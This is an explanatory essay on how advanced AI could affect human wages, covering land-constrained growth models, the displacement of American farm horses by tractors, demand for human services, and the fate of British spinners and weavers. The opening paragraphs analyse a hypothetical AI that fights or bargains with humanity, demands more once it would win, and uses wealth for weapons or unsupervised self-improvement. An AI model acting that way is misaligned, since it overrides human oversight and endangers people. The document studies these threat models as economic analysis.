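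Salib and Goldstein agree that trade would not protect people from an AI that had no use for their work and could win a war against them while losing almost nothing. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to do this, because it would have to win too quickly and cleanly for people to destroy resources even as they lost. They suggest that people could make a war more damaging for the AI by preparing to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. As the second row shows, a side that could do a lot of damage might get a better deal even if it was almost certain to lose. The threat would work only if the AI believed people would carry it out and could not stop them first.

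A deal also might not last. *Will AI and humanity go to war* argues that rapid changes in power make promises hard to believe. If people and an AI agreed to split everything equally while they were evenly matched, the AI would have reason to demand more once it was almost sure to win a war. People who expected this might attack while they still had a chance. The two sides might also disagree about who would win, because AI's abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war before.

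The paper recommends measuring AI's abilities more carefully and limiting how fast they grow. Salib and Goldstein would let an AI keep property rights only if it did not use its wealth to gain weapons or political influence, or to improve itself without human oversight. Someone would have to enforce these conditions against an AI that was becoming richer through trade. If enforcement failed, the property rights could help the AI become strong enough to break the peace they were meant to protect.

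## What happens to wages when land and energy are fixed

Comparative advantage leaves open how low a wage might fall. Matthew Barnett's essay for Epoch AI approaches this with a standard economic formula, extended to include land:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

Y is total output. L is the number of workers, both human and AI, because advanced AI can do anything a person can. K is capital, such as factories, roads and tools. W is land, which stands for every fixed resource, and A is productivity, the level of technology.

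The exponents add up to 1 because an identical second Earth would double output. But land is fixed, so doubling only workers and capital produces less than twice as much.

The wage is the marginal product of labour, or the rate at which output rises with L:

w = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b × W^c = a × Y / L

Workers as a group therefore receive the fraction a of all income, owners of capital receive b, and landowners receive c. The table uses a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, which are round numbers for illustration.

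| Change | Output | Wage | Rent per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times the workers | 63 times | 6% of its old level | 63 times |
| 1,000 times the workers and capital | 501 times | 50% | 501 times |
| The same, with doubled productivity | 1,002 times | 100% | 1,002 times |

How far wages fall depends heavily on whether capital grows with the number of workers. If only the number of workers grows a thousandfold, the wage falls to 1,000^−0.4 of its original level, or about 6%, because each worker has a thousandth of the tools and a thousandth of the land. If capital keeps pace, only land is short, and the wage falls to 1,000^−0.1 of its original level, or about half. Barnett notes that the world's compute doubles every few years, while doubling the US railway network would be a huge task. But AI workers could help build railways, so capital would probably keep up at least partly.

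*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised 2025) estimates that the Nvidia chips of early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain. That capacity has doubled about every ten months. At this rate, AI workers would match the world's roughly 3.6 billion human workers in about seven years and outnumber them a thousand to one in about 15. If each then ran on one of today's chips, together they would draw 5,800 terawatts, about 300 times the world's current energy use. Unless chips became far more efficient, AI workers would stop multiplying well before they outnumbered humans a thousand to one.

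### Why food could become dear before wages collapse

The wage in the table buys an average mix of everything the economy makes. Growing food takes more land than making most other things, so its price would rise faster than the average. Dividing the wage by the rent shows how much land a worker can afford:

w / rent per hectare = (a / c) × (W / L)

Neither technology (A) nor capital (K) appears on the right side of the equation, so if the number of workers rises a thousandfold, a day's wage will rent a thousandth as much land as before, however much technology or capital the economy has.

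If workers and capital both grew a thousandfold, a wage of $70 a day would fall to $35, or about $12,800 a year. A Midwestern hectare that now rents for $600 a year would rent for about $300,000. A person living on nothing but corn needs about a fiftieth of a hectare, which would rent for $6,000 a year. The average diet takes nearly ten times as much land, so the worker could pay for corn but not for an average diet. Doubling productivity would double both the wage and the rent, so it would help only if farmers could also feed each person from less land.

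*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) similarly argues that workers can end up worse off even if wages keep up with the price of manufactured goods, because richer people outbid them for homes near city centres.

The formula probably overstates the early pressure on farmland, because it treats all land as the same. AI's owners could fill deserts with solar panels and servers long before they needed farmland.

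### If land is hard to replace

The formula also fixes landowners' share of income at 10%, however scarce land becomes. Under it, when land becomes 1% more expensive relative to other inputs, firms use 1% less of it relative to those inputs. Economists call this response the elasticity of substitution, and here it equals 1. If land is harder to replace than this, the elasticity is below 1, so firms have to keep renting land as its price rises, and landowners' share of income grows.

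Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, use a more general formula that allows for this. With land's share starting at 10%, it becomes

Y = A × [0.9 × X^ρ + 0.1 × W^ρ]^(1/ρ)

X combines workers and capital, and X and W both start at 1. The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). The middle columns below show what happens when workers and capital grow a thousandfold. The last column shows how much they would have to grow for a wage of $70 a day to fall to $4.28, the cost of a healthy diet in 2025, with technology and the price of the diet unchanged.

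| Elasticity | Output | Land's share of income | Wage | Growth that cuts $70 to $4.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 816 times | 0.4% | 90% | No amount |
| 1 | 501 times | 10% | 50% | 1.4 trillion times |
| 0.8 | 219 times | 38% | 15% | 5,200 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 99% | 0.01% | 31 times |

With an elasticity of 1, fixed land alone would push the average wage down to the cost of a diet only after workers and capital had grown 1.4 trillion-fold. If energy use grew in step with them, that would take about 7% of the Sun's output. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 31-fold increase would be enough. Barnett's argument therefore depends much more on how easily firms can do without land than on land being fixed.

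### Where wages stop falling

As on the farm, wages cannot stay below subsistence when all the workers are people. For thousands of years they could not rise far above it either, because better harvests led to more people. Economists call such an economy Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who described it in 1798.

AI workers remove this floor on wages. Their owners keep adding more of them as long as each earns more than it costs, so the wage can fall to the cost of an AI worker. Barnett takes this cost to be the energy the AI worker needs, but an owner who has not yet bought the machine will also want to recover its price, with interest.

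Running one of today's AI chips for eight hours takes about 12.8 kilowatt-hours, which cost $1.28 at 10 cents each. Renting the chip for that long costs $16 at $2 an hour. If one chip could do a person's job, the person could earn up to $16 a day while chips were scarce. If chips became so cheap that electricity was the only real cost, the limit would fall to $1.28, less than a third of the cost of a healthy diet. If the job took ten chips, the electricity alone would cost $12.80, and a person could live on less than that.

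The floor for AI workers can also keep falling, because engineers can make chips more efficient, while a person's need for food hardly changes.

Better technology might not raise wages above this floor for long. Suppose the wage equals the cost of an AI worker and then productivity doubles. Each AI worker now earns twice what it costs, so owners add more. With the exponents used above, the wage returns to its starting level once workers and capital have grown 1,024-fold, and landowners keep the lasting gain. Trammell and Korinek similarly find that in an economy with fixed land, wages stagnate in the long run if progress helps people and machines equally. If progress improves only machines, and machines are perfect substitutes for people, wages fall.

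Korinek and Stiglitz describe what this might look like if people did not own the AI systems, or could no longer control them. AI systems need energy, silicon and aluminium to multiply, and the computing power a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. The food and housing a child needs have changed much less. At first AI would mostly need things people have little use for, such as silicon, and people would gain from cheap goods. Later it would bid up the prices of land and energy.

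The population could then shrink without a famine, because more couples might decide they could not afford the space and education they wanted for their children. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that it may be necessary to give people permanent rights to a flow of energy and to limit their ability to sell their land to AI systems. They compare the result to a human "reservation" in a world that AI dominates.

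### What other models assume about resources

Economists who model advanced AI reach different conclusions about wages partly because they make different assumptions about resources.

| Model | Assumption | Wages in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Stiglitz | Capital can keep pace with AI workers | Unchanged |
| Korinek and Stiglitz | Land is also needed, and is fixed | Fall |
| Korinek and Suh | No fixed resource, and enough tasks stay human | Can rise for ever |
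| Korinek and Suh | A fixed resource earns 10% of income | Rise, then fall to the return on capital |
| Restrepo | Only labour and compute are scarce | Average wage above its level before AI |

In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, adding a machine worker at first lowers existing workers' income by exactly as much as it raises the income of the owners of other inputs. In the farm example at the start, the machine cut the three workers' pay by 60 sacks and raised the landowner's rent by 60. The wage recovers if those other inputs can multiply too, but not if one of them is land.

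In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines take over the easy tasks first. While enough hard tasks remain, people concentrate on those, and growing capital makes their work more valuable. If the hard tasks run out, a worker's labor is worth no more than a machine's, and wages collapse. In a scenario where full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three years.

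A burst of automation can also push wages down for a while, even if some tasks remain for humans. In another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, machines take over many tasks faster than capital can grow. Wages collapse, then start to rise around year nine, when there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

Korinek and Suh then add a fixed supply of minerals. The supply of hard tasks is still endless, but wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce. The shortage of minerals eventually makes further investment unprofitable, so capital stops growing while automation continues. People crowd into the few remaining tasks until their pay falls to what a machine earns.

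How far wages fall in such models is partly arbitrary. The economist Philip Trammell, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, objects to Korinek and Suh's calculation for an economy without fixed resources. Once machines and people are interchangeable, output is A × K + B × L, where K is capital and L is labor, and the wage is B. Economists cannot estimate B from today's data, because production now requires both workers and machines. Trammell reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the method, and their joint paper repeats the criticism.

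Restrepo reaches his more hopeful result by imagining a zone without AI. If wages outside the zone fell below their pre-AI level, some workers could move in, produce what they used to produce, and be better off. In a competitive economy, wages outside therefore cannot stay below that level. This argument holds if production in the zone requires only the workers' own labor. If it also requires land and energy, the workers have to outbid the AI economy for them, and Restrepo accepts that the argument then fails.

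He adds that AI could help to increase the supply of energy and usable land, and that the total of wages and land rents would rise in any case. The formula at the start of this section gives the same result. Suppose the economy begins with an output of 100, of which people earn 60 in wages and 10 in rent. After a thousandfold increase in workers and capital, people's wages are 30 and rents are about 5,010. If people still own the land, they are about 70 times richer as a group, but a tenant who lives on wages alone has lost half their income.

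Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that Restrepo's result requires AI to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. They also note that he compares full automation with no automation. Some work is already automated, so today's workers could lose from automating the rest even if going from no automation to full automation would have left them better off.

### When wages fall

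Trammell finds that full automation reliably lowers wages if machines are nearly perfect substitutes for people and if doubling workers and capital less than doubles output, as it does when land is fixed. Barnett commented that these two conditions are almost exactly his own.

The table applies Trammell's simplest formulas to one person (P = 1) and a growing number of machine workers (M).

| Output | What it means | Wage with no machines | Wage with 99 machines |
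|---|---|---|---|
| √(M + P) | Interchangeable, and resources are short | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| M + P | Interchangeable, no shortage | 1 | 1 |
| (√M + √P)² | People still add something different, no shortage | 1 | 11 |

Trammell argues, contrary to a common worry, that people could still earn a decent wage even if a robot could do their job using one kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a kilowatt-hour could do a day's valuable work, power companies could charge a lot for it, and a person doing the same work could still earn a lot. The worry is right only if having so many robots makes each extra worker less productive.

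In Trammell and Korinek's model with fixed land, if progress improves only machines, wages fall when the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is above 1/c, where c is land's share. With a land share of 5%, the threshold is 20. At that elasticity, a 1% rise in the relative cost of people would make firms use 20% fewer of them relative to machines. If land's share grew to 50%, the threshold would drop to 2, so machines could be much poorer substitutes for people and still lower wages. Advanced AI could do every job, so the elasticity might well be above 20, although customers who want a human musician or priest would lower it.

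Wages can also fall when no resource is fixed. Suppose firms can use capital either as tools for workers or in factories that need no people. If those factories become more productive, firms move capital into them and leave workers with fewer tools, which could reduce wages while plenty of land is still free. Suppose also that a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people goes to capital. In Trammell's formula for this case, making the automatic factories 100 times as productive cuts the wage to a tenth of what it was. To prevent that, the tools would have to make each worker ten times as productive.

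### How scarce resources are today

About 3% of the world's income went to owners of natural resources in 2019. Eden and Kuruc find that this resource share has stayed below 5% and shown no trend since 1970, although the world's population has doubled. They count fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture, but not the land under homes and offices.

With an elasticity of 1, a thousandfold increase in workers and capital would leave wages at 71% of their old level if the share is 5%, and at 81% if it is 3%.

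Since 1970, labour and capital have grown much faster than the use of farmland, timber and fresh water. If resources were hard to replace and technology had helped all inputs equally, their share should have risen, but it has stayed flat. By Eden and Kuruc's formula, a steady share implies an elasticity of about 1, one of the milder cases in the table above.

This is the best evidence against an early collapse of wages, but it covers a period in which capital grew only several-fold. Firms may find it easy to cut their land use by half but very hard to eliminate the last tenth. Resources may also have looked easy to replace because inventors found ways to use less of them, which they could do again. Korinek and Stiglitz expect that if land's share grew, inventors would turn to saving land, and growth would eventually depend on how fast they succeeded.

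Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit on resources is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future. People use only a tiny fraction of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, and rare-earth metals occur at low concentrations throughout the crust. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell expects the resource share to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but says it may stay low for a long time.

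That time could be shorter than the present share suggests, because an economy that needs little land can grow very fast. In Trammell and Korinek's model, the long-run growth rate equals productivity growth divided by land's share. If productivity rises by 1% a year and land's share is 5%, output grows by 20% a year. If energy use grew as fast, it would reach 60 times today's level in about 22 years, enough for waste heat to warm the Earth noticeably.

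### Whether technology can stay ahead

More workers also produce more ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once. Eden and Kuruc cite estimates that a 1% larger population raises productivity by 0.2% to 0.5% in the long run. Sharing natural resources among more people lowers productivity by only about 0.03%.

If AI workers contributed to research as people do, a thousandfold increase in their number would eventually multiply productivity by between 4 and 32. The halved wage in the first table would then become 2 to 16 times today's wage, but the productivity gain would not change how much land a worker could rent with it. Korinek and Suh also find that automated research can make wages soar, but they expect fixed resources to eventually limit both research and production, and they have not modelled the two together.

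Barnett argues that technological progress cannot keep wages from falling forever as the number of AI workers grows. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This calculation shows that growth must end but gives little idea when, and Barnett believes technology is still far from its physical limits. When innovation slows, more AI workers will again mean lower wages.

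For now, more automation may still raise pay. Kausik (2026) estimates that it would in all twelve industrialised countries studied, and that the fall in labour's share of income accounted for 16% of US wage growth between 1954 and 2019. These estimates come from economies where much of the work still requires people.

Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These odds are his judgement and are not calculated from the formula. He allows for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to let AI run companies and governments.

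Land scarcity alone does little to justify the 20-year figure for wages falling below subsistence. At resources' current share of income, a thousandfold increase in workers and capital would cut wages by less than a third, and a 41% rise in productivity would offset that. Wages could fall below subsistence that soon if AI workers multiplied much faster than the factories and power lines they use, if firms moved capital away from human workers, or if resources proved much harder to replace than they have been since 1970.

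## Why horses were not redeployed, and how people differ

American horses' pay in effect fell below subsistence when their work became worth less than the cost of keeping them. Until about 1910, each new machine had created other work for horses, so they looked as redeployable as people do now, but fifty years later nearly all of them were gone.

### New work from canals and railways

A horse towing a canal barge can move about 50 times as much as a horse pulling a cart. When canal building sped up in England around 1750, some observers expected carriers to need far fewer horses. The essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains that cheaper transport led people to send much more freight. Nobody knows whether this kept as many horses at work along the canals, but national demand for horses held steady or grew.

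Railways competed with horses more directly. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and by 1833 the railway had left only one. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and this local work more than replaced the long journeys. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In the United States, the number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*

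### The engine

White explains in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* that early petrol tractors could plough but were too heavy and too low to work among growing corn or cotton. So farmers who bought one kept horses too. In a 1915 booklet, a tractor maker assured them that they would always need some horses for light jobs.

Manufacturers then removed the limits one by one. In the 1920s they brought out tractors that could drive other machinery and work between rows of crops, and in the 1930s they added rubber tyres, which made tractors useful for hauling. Cars and lorries took over the roads. Tractors supplied 11% of the pulling power on American farms in 1920, 65% in 1940 and 97% in 1960, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001).

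Figures for the peak number of horses differ mainly because some leave out mules. In 1918 American farms had about 21 million horses and over 5 million mules, which together make the 26.7 million that Olmstead and Rhode report. Totals above 27 million also include animals in cities and mines. By 1960 only 3.1 million horses and mules remained, according to Marketplace (2013), a fall of 88% from the combined peak, or about 85% from the 21 million horses alone.

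The shift from horses to tractors was well under way before most people could see it. In 1940, 53% of farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, while under 5% had a tractor and no horses or mules. But in most years since the mid-1920s, horses had made up only 15% to 30% of the new pulling power farmers acquired.

Horse numbers fell mostly because breeders produced fewer foals. Olmstead and Rhode compare the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising one. When the price is lower, breeders lose money on each foal. Inflation-adjusted horse prices more than halved between 1915 and 1925, and by 1931 breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals a year needed to keep numbers steady. Many farmers kept their old animals out of affection. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, only 6% went to federally inspected slaughterhouses.

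### The land that grew their feed

A farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, more than six times what the average person uses today. Feeding horses and mules took 93 million acres in 1915, or 27% of the cropland Americans harvested, but only 5 million by 1960. Farmers used most of the freed land to grow food and fibre for people, and some of it went back to grass or forest. Horses had also grazed about 80 million acres of pasture, most of which went to dairy cows and beef cattle.

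The freed cropland would supply nearly 190 million people at today's world average. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, the historian Matthew Lowenstein argues that people were fond of horses, but not enough to give up that much land to them forever. He thinks an AI with its own goals would have the same incentive to stop leaving people the resources they live on.

Horses' land became available because their work had lost its value, not because anyone outbid them for it, and their feed became cheaper as they disappeared. Earlier sections describe a different kind of competition, in which AI's owners drive up the price of land while people still need it.

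### Why comparative advantage did not save them

The essay on horse employment uses made-up numbers to show how a horse can have a comparative advantage and still lose its job. A ton-mile is one ton moved one mile.

| | Ploughing in a day | Hauling in a day | Hauling given up per acre ploughed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 acre | 5 ton-miles | 5 ton-miles |
| Tractor | 5 acres | 50 ton-miles | 10 ton-miles |

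The horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing because it gives up less hauling per acre ploughed than the tractor does. Suppose a farmer has one horse, one tractor and three acres to plough each day, and earns money by hauling goods in the time left over. If the tractor does all the ploughing, it has time to haul 20 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor can haul 30. The horse's ploughing adds 10 ton-miles of hauling, twice what the horse could haul by itself.

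If hauling pays 20 cents per ton-mile, the horse adds $2 a day. The farmer will keep it if its upkeep costs $1.60 a day and get rid of it if the upkeep costs $2.40, although its comparative advantage is the same in both cases.

The example assumes the farmer has only one tractor. If the farmer could hire a second one, the horse's day of ploughing would be worth at most a fifth of the tractor's daily hire price. Cheaper tractors therefore made horses less valuable even at the work that suited them best.

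### Why cheaper feed was not enough

The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which should have made horses cheaper to keep. When a reader pointed this out, the essay's author suggested that farmers probably gave up horses because of the other costs of keeping them, since tractors did not make stables, vets or the farmer's time any cheaper. The table extends the example by halving the prices of both hauling and feed.

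| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the horse's work | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Feed | $0.80 | $0.40 |
| Stabling and care | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Left for the farmer | $0.40 | −$0.20 |

Horses took a lot of time to care for. Figures in Olmstead and Rhode imply that around 1920 farmers spent about 60 hours a year looking after each animal, on top of growing its feed. A horse also needs food and care on days when it does no work, while an idle tractor costs little.

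In cities, a stable also took up expensive land. The number of horses kept outside farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925, when farms still had most of theirs. That fits the explanation, although motor vehicles could also replace city horses before tractors could do every farm job. Another reader pointed out that cities rebuilt their streets for cars, which made horses less useful. People might likewise find it harder to do their jobs once most of their colleagues were AIs.

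AI could affect people's living costs differently from how tractors affected the cost of keeping horses. Tractors ran on oil and did not compete with horses for hay, whereas AI needs electricity and land, so its owners could drive up food prices. But advanced AI could also build houses and provide medical care, which might lower living costs in a way tractors never did for horses.

### Leontief's comparison

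The economist Wassily Leontief made the comparison between horses and workers famous. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he used horses to criticise the usual measure of productivity, which divides output by the number of workers. If harvests stay the same while the number of horses falls by 90%, the harvest per horse rises tenfold, even though no horse works any better. Rising output per worker therefore doesn't prove that employers still need workers.

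Three years later, Leontief warned that past experience was no longer a reliable guide, because earlier machines had replaced muscles but computers were starting to replace the human nervous system. *Automation and Job Loss* (Conversable Economist, 2016) reproduces the passage. Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that people would become less important in production, just as horses had in farming before tractors replaced them all.

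Most economists rejected the comparison, partly because later events did not fit it. US unemployment passed 10% in 1982 but has generally stayed far below that since, and median wages have risen little after inflation but have not fallen. Economists also objected that the comparison assumes a fixed amount of work to share out, an error they call the lump of labour fallacy. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues argued in 2015 that comparative advantage would leave most workers with useful things to do.

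Someone in 1900 could have used both of those arguments to predict that horses would keep their work. Brynjolfsson and McAfee imagine an economist of the time dismissing worries about horses as a "lump of equine labor fallacy". Leontief's forecast failed because the computers of the 1980s, like the tractors of 1915, could do only part of the work. That failure is a good reason to doubt his timing, but weak evidence about the effects of machines that could do all of the work.

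### What people have that horses lacked

People can use better tools. A farmer could learn to drive a tractor and produce far more, while a horse's strength improved only slowly through breeding. But wages will hold steady only if the tools improve fast enough. In a simple model by the horse essay's author, if fully automatic production improves by 10% a year, the technology that people work with must improve by about 3.3% a year.

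Unlike horses, people can also own property and vote. Brynjolfsson and McAfee note that people own all private wealth and could share the income from machines, as Alaska does with some of its oil money. They could also vote to restrict machines, or revolt. However, the poorest half of the population has generally owned little more than 5% of all wealth. These differences could keep people fed without jobs, but they do not make a person's work worth more to an employer.

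People are worse placed than horses in one respect. When horses lost their value, breeders produced fewer of them, which slowed the fall in the value of those that remained. Parents do not have children to sell their labour, so the number of workers would adjust more slowly, and wages might fall further.

For employment, the most important difference between people and horses is that customers sometimes want a person to do the work. Growing demand for transport did not help horses once engines could meet it. It is harder for a machine to meet the demand for a human teacher or musician. Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider this the strongest reason to expect human work to last.

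### Where the saved money goes

In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht (2026) builds on this by asking what people buy with the money they save when AI makes something cheaper. Demand for human labour would disappear entirely only if they spent every dollar on things that no person had helped to make, deliver or sell. So far the savings have gone towards services, where workers receive a larger share of the income. In 1929 most American consumer spending went on goods, but about two-thirds now goes on services.

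Albrecht then supposes that AI takes over 85% of the economy. If people spend the other 15% on things like care for the elderly, live performance and skilled trades, and at least 30% of that money pays for human labour, workers' share of all income is at least

0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, or 4.5%

This is a floor only if both assumed inputs are right. Suppose workers now receive 60% of income. If that share fell to 4.5% and the economy did not grow, a wage of $70 a day would fall to $5.25, about a dollar more than a healthy diet cost in 2025. Albrecht replies that the economy would grow. If it grew 13-fold, the average wage would recover, but if rents also rose 13-fold, that wage would rent only a thirteenth as much land as it does now.

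The economist Alex Imas expects more spending on what he calls the relational sector, where the person providing a service is part of what the customer pays for. In *What will be scarce?*, he gives nursing, teaching, childcare and hospitality as examples, and says such sectors employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. Starbucks tried running its cafes with more automation and fewer workers, then decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas.

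Imas cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who found that over 75% of past shifts in spending between sectors happened because people grew richer, and the rest because prices changed. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap is wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

He also has experimental evidence that people value what others cannot have. *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2024) found that people would pay more for a product when the experimenters barred others from buying it. In later work with Graelin Mandel, he found that making an art print exclusive raised its value by 44% if a person had made it, but by only 21% if AI had.

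Abel and Johnson found contrary evidence in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*. They gave 654 people the start of a short story and told some of them that AI had written it. Those readers rated the story lower but were willing to pay just as much to finish it. The art experiment measured how much exclusivity adds to the price, and most of what people buy is not exclusive. Neither experiment tested nursing or teaching, which matter far more for jobs than art and fiction do.

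### Why that demand might shrink

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Philip Trammell begins with the case for optimism. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods a person consumes and L the amount of human service. Suppose the person's satisfaction is

u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human services. But each extra unit adds less than the one before, so as K grows, people would rather spend their next dollar on human services. The middle column below shows the share of their spending that goes to human labour if L stays at 1.

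| Machine-made goods (K) | Nothing new to buy | New kinds of goods keep pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 52% | 2% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% |

The right-hand column assumes that inventors keep coming up with new goods, so the maximum satisfaction that machines can provide grows in step with K. People then never tire of machine-made goods, and labour's share shrinks.

Trammell thinks the right-hand column is closer to what will happen. Original Coca-Cola had over half of the American soda market in 1940 and has less than a fifth today. People still liked it, but companies kept inventing other drinks. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and tents and spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and phones.

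Time could also limit demand. Going to a concert takes an evening that could be spent on something else, and if AI-made entertainment became good enough, people might turn down the concert even if it were free. Other scarce things, such as beaches and historical artefacts, would compete for rich people's money. People could also seek status by owning more companies instead of employing more servants.

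Imas answers that performers are too small a group to judge by, since care, teaching and hospitality are already large parts of the economy. But customers may employ nurses and teachers because they want a person or because no machine can yet do the whole job, and today's spending data do not show which. Trammell, commenting on Imas's essay, makes a similar objection to using the habits of the rich as a guide. Since the Middle Ages, rich people have spent more on human services than poor people have, yet society has become hundreds of times richer and still spends almost nothing on performers.

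The recent record favours Trammell somewhat. Both essays cite Joachim Hubmer's finding that richer American households spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive goods. Yet labour's share of income fell as the United States grew richer, because new technology created more uses for capital.

Albrecht and Trammell disagree less than they seem to. Albrecht's floor is 4.5%, and Trammell gives 5% as an example of a share too low to change the consequences for inequality much. Trammell also warns that a few star entertainers might receive most of what remained. Imas accepts that labour's share may fall and that land, energy and compute may absorb much of the income. He is less hopeful about poor countries that make goods for rich ones.

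Some demand for horses remained after the engine arrived. In 1999 the United States had 5.3 million horses, more than in 1960, and people kept almost all of them for recreation. That was a fifth of the number of horses and mules on farms in 1918, although the country's human population had more than doubled since then.

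## What happened to people displaced by earlier machines and land uses

People have fared far better than horses over two centuries of new machines. Wages in industrial countries are many times what they were in 1800, and most adults who want a job have one. Forecasts of the end of work have repeatedly failed. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin cited a union leader's prediction that within thirty years, 2% of the world's workers might be enough to produce everything people wanted to buy, but billions of people were still working in 2025.

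*The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) concludes that machines did not cause large-scale unemployment even during Britain's Industrial Revolution. It explains that the machines of the time could do only a few of the things people do. A power loom wove cloth, but mill owners still needed mechanics to repair it, supervisors to run the factory and accountants to keep the books. New products also created new industries, so a weaver's child could become an engineer or a telegraph operator.

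People also took some of the gain as free time. In Western industrial countries, the average employee worked about 2,950 hours in 1870 and 1,500 in 1998. Jobs kept up with population partly because each job took about half as many hours.

The record is less reassuring about the people who lost their work. Mokyr and colleagues accept that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with the productivity of the Industrial Revolution. The statement "displaced workers always found other work" therefore combines two claims, one about those workers and one about the young people who would otherwise have followed them into the trade.

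### Spinners and weavers

Around 1770, roughly 700,000 people in Britain, or 8% of the population, spun yarn by hand, according to Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*. Nearly all of them were women, who fitted spinning around farm work and other jobs. By 1830 machines had raised output per spinner more than a hundredfold. In 1851, less than 1% of the population worked in the factory jobs the machines created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

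Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider compared written reports on women's work. Around 1770, the agricultural writer Arthur Young found that women had work almost everywhere he asked. Of the 1,563 parishes that answered a government survey in 1834, 34% reported little or irregular work for women, and 14% reported none. Half of the places Young had also covered now had little or irregular work for women.

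Schneider presents this as evidence against Mokyr's view that technology has never caused mass unemployment. Other changes probably contributed, since farming slumped after 1815 and Britain's population nearly doubled between the two surveys. But several parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it. Women's paid employment did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s, so the next generation of women may not have recovered either.

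The spinning machines at first created work for men. Weavers still used hand looms and could not keep up with the supply of cheap yarn. In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2016), the economic historian Robert Allen estimates that Britain had nearly 250,000 hand-loom weavers by the 1810s. In the best years they earned two or three times as much as a labourer.

High pay in a new job can shorten the job's life by making it worthwhile to invent a machine to replace the workers, as happened to hand weavers. William Horrocks's power loom of 1803 passed the thread across the cloth about 35 times a minute, while a good hand weaver averaged 65. The loom could still make a profit because it ran longer each day and women operated it for lower wages. Allen calculates that if weavers had earned only a labourer's pay, a power loom would have needed about 64 passes a minute to be worth building.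 In Ulster, where wages were lower, linen weavers kept their hand looms until the 1850s.

The weavers' earnings collapsed in the 1820s and eventually fell to bare subsistence. By the middle of the century, building labourers earned three to four times as much as weavers. Many weavers still kept working at their looms for years. Mokyr and colleagues call the transition largely "a one-generation affair", because the weavers' children found jobs in mills and new trades, but for a weaver who was 30 in 1820 it lasted the rest of his working life.

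### When wages fell behind output

Other British workers also waited a long time to benefit. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while wages rose by only 12% after inflation. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in the 1840s.

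In Allen's model, the new technology made capital more profitable, and its owners saved and invested much of their profit. Wages began to keep pace once the country had enough capital to use the new methods fully.

In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) disputes the size of the gap. He corrects Allen's figures and lists two higher estimates of wage growth, one by Humphries and Weisdorf and one by Clark, but sees no good reason to prefer them.

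| Change from 1780 to 1840 | Output per worker | Wages after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Allen | 46% | 12% |
| Crafts's correction | 39% | 18% |
| With Humphries and Weisdorf's wages | 39% | 35% |
| With Clark's wages | 39% | 47% |

Crafts also disagrees with Allen about who gained. Allen estimates that workers' share of national income fell from 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860. Crafts finds that it rose slightly, to 60%, and that profits grew at the expense of land rents instead. Workers' living standards could still lag, because factory goods became cheaper much faster than the things workers bought. A weekly wage might buy far more cotton cloth than before but little more bread.

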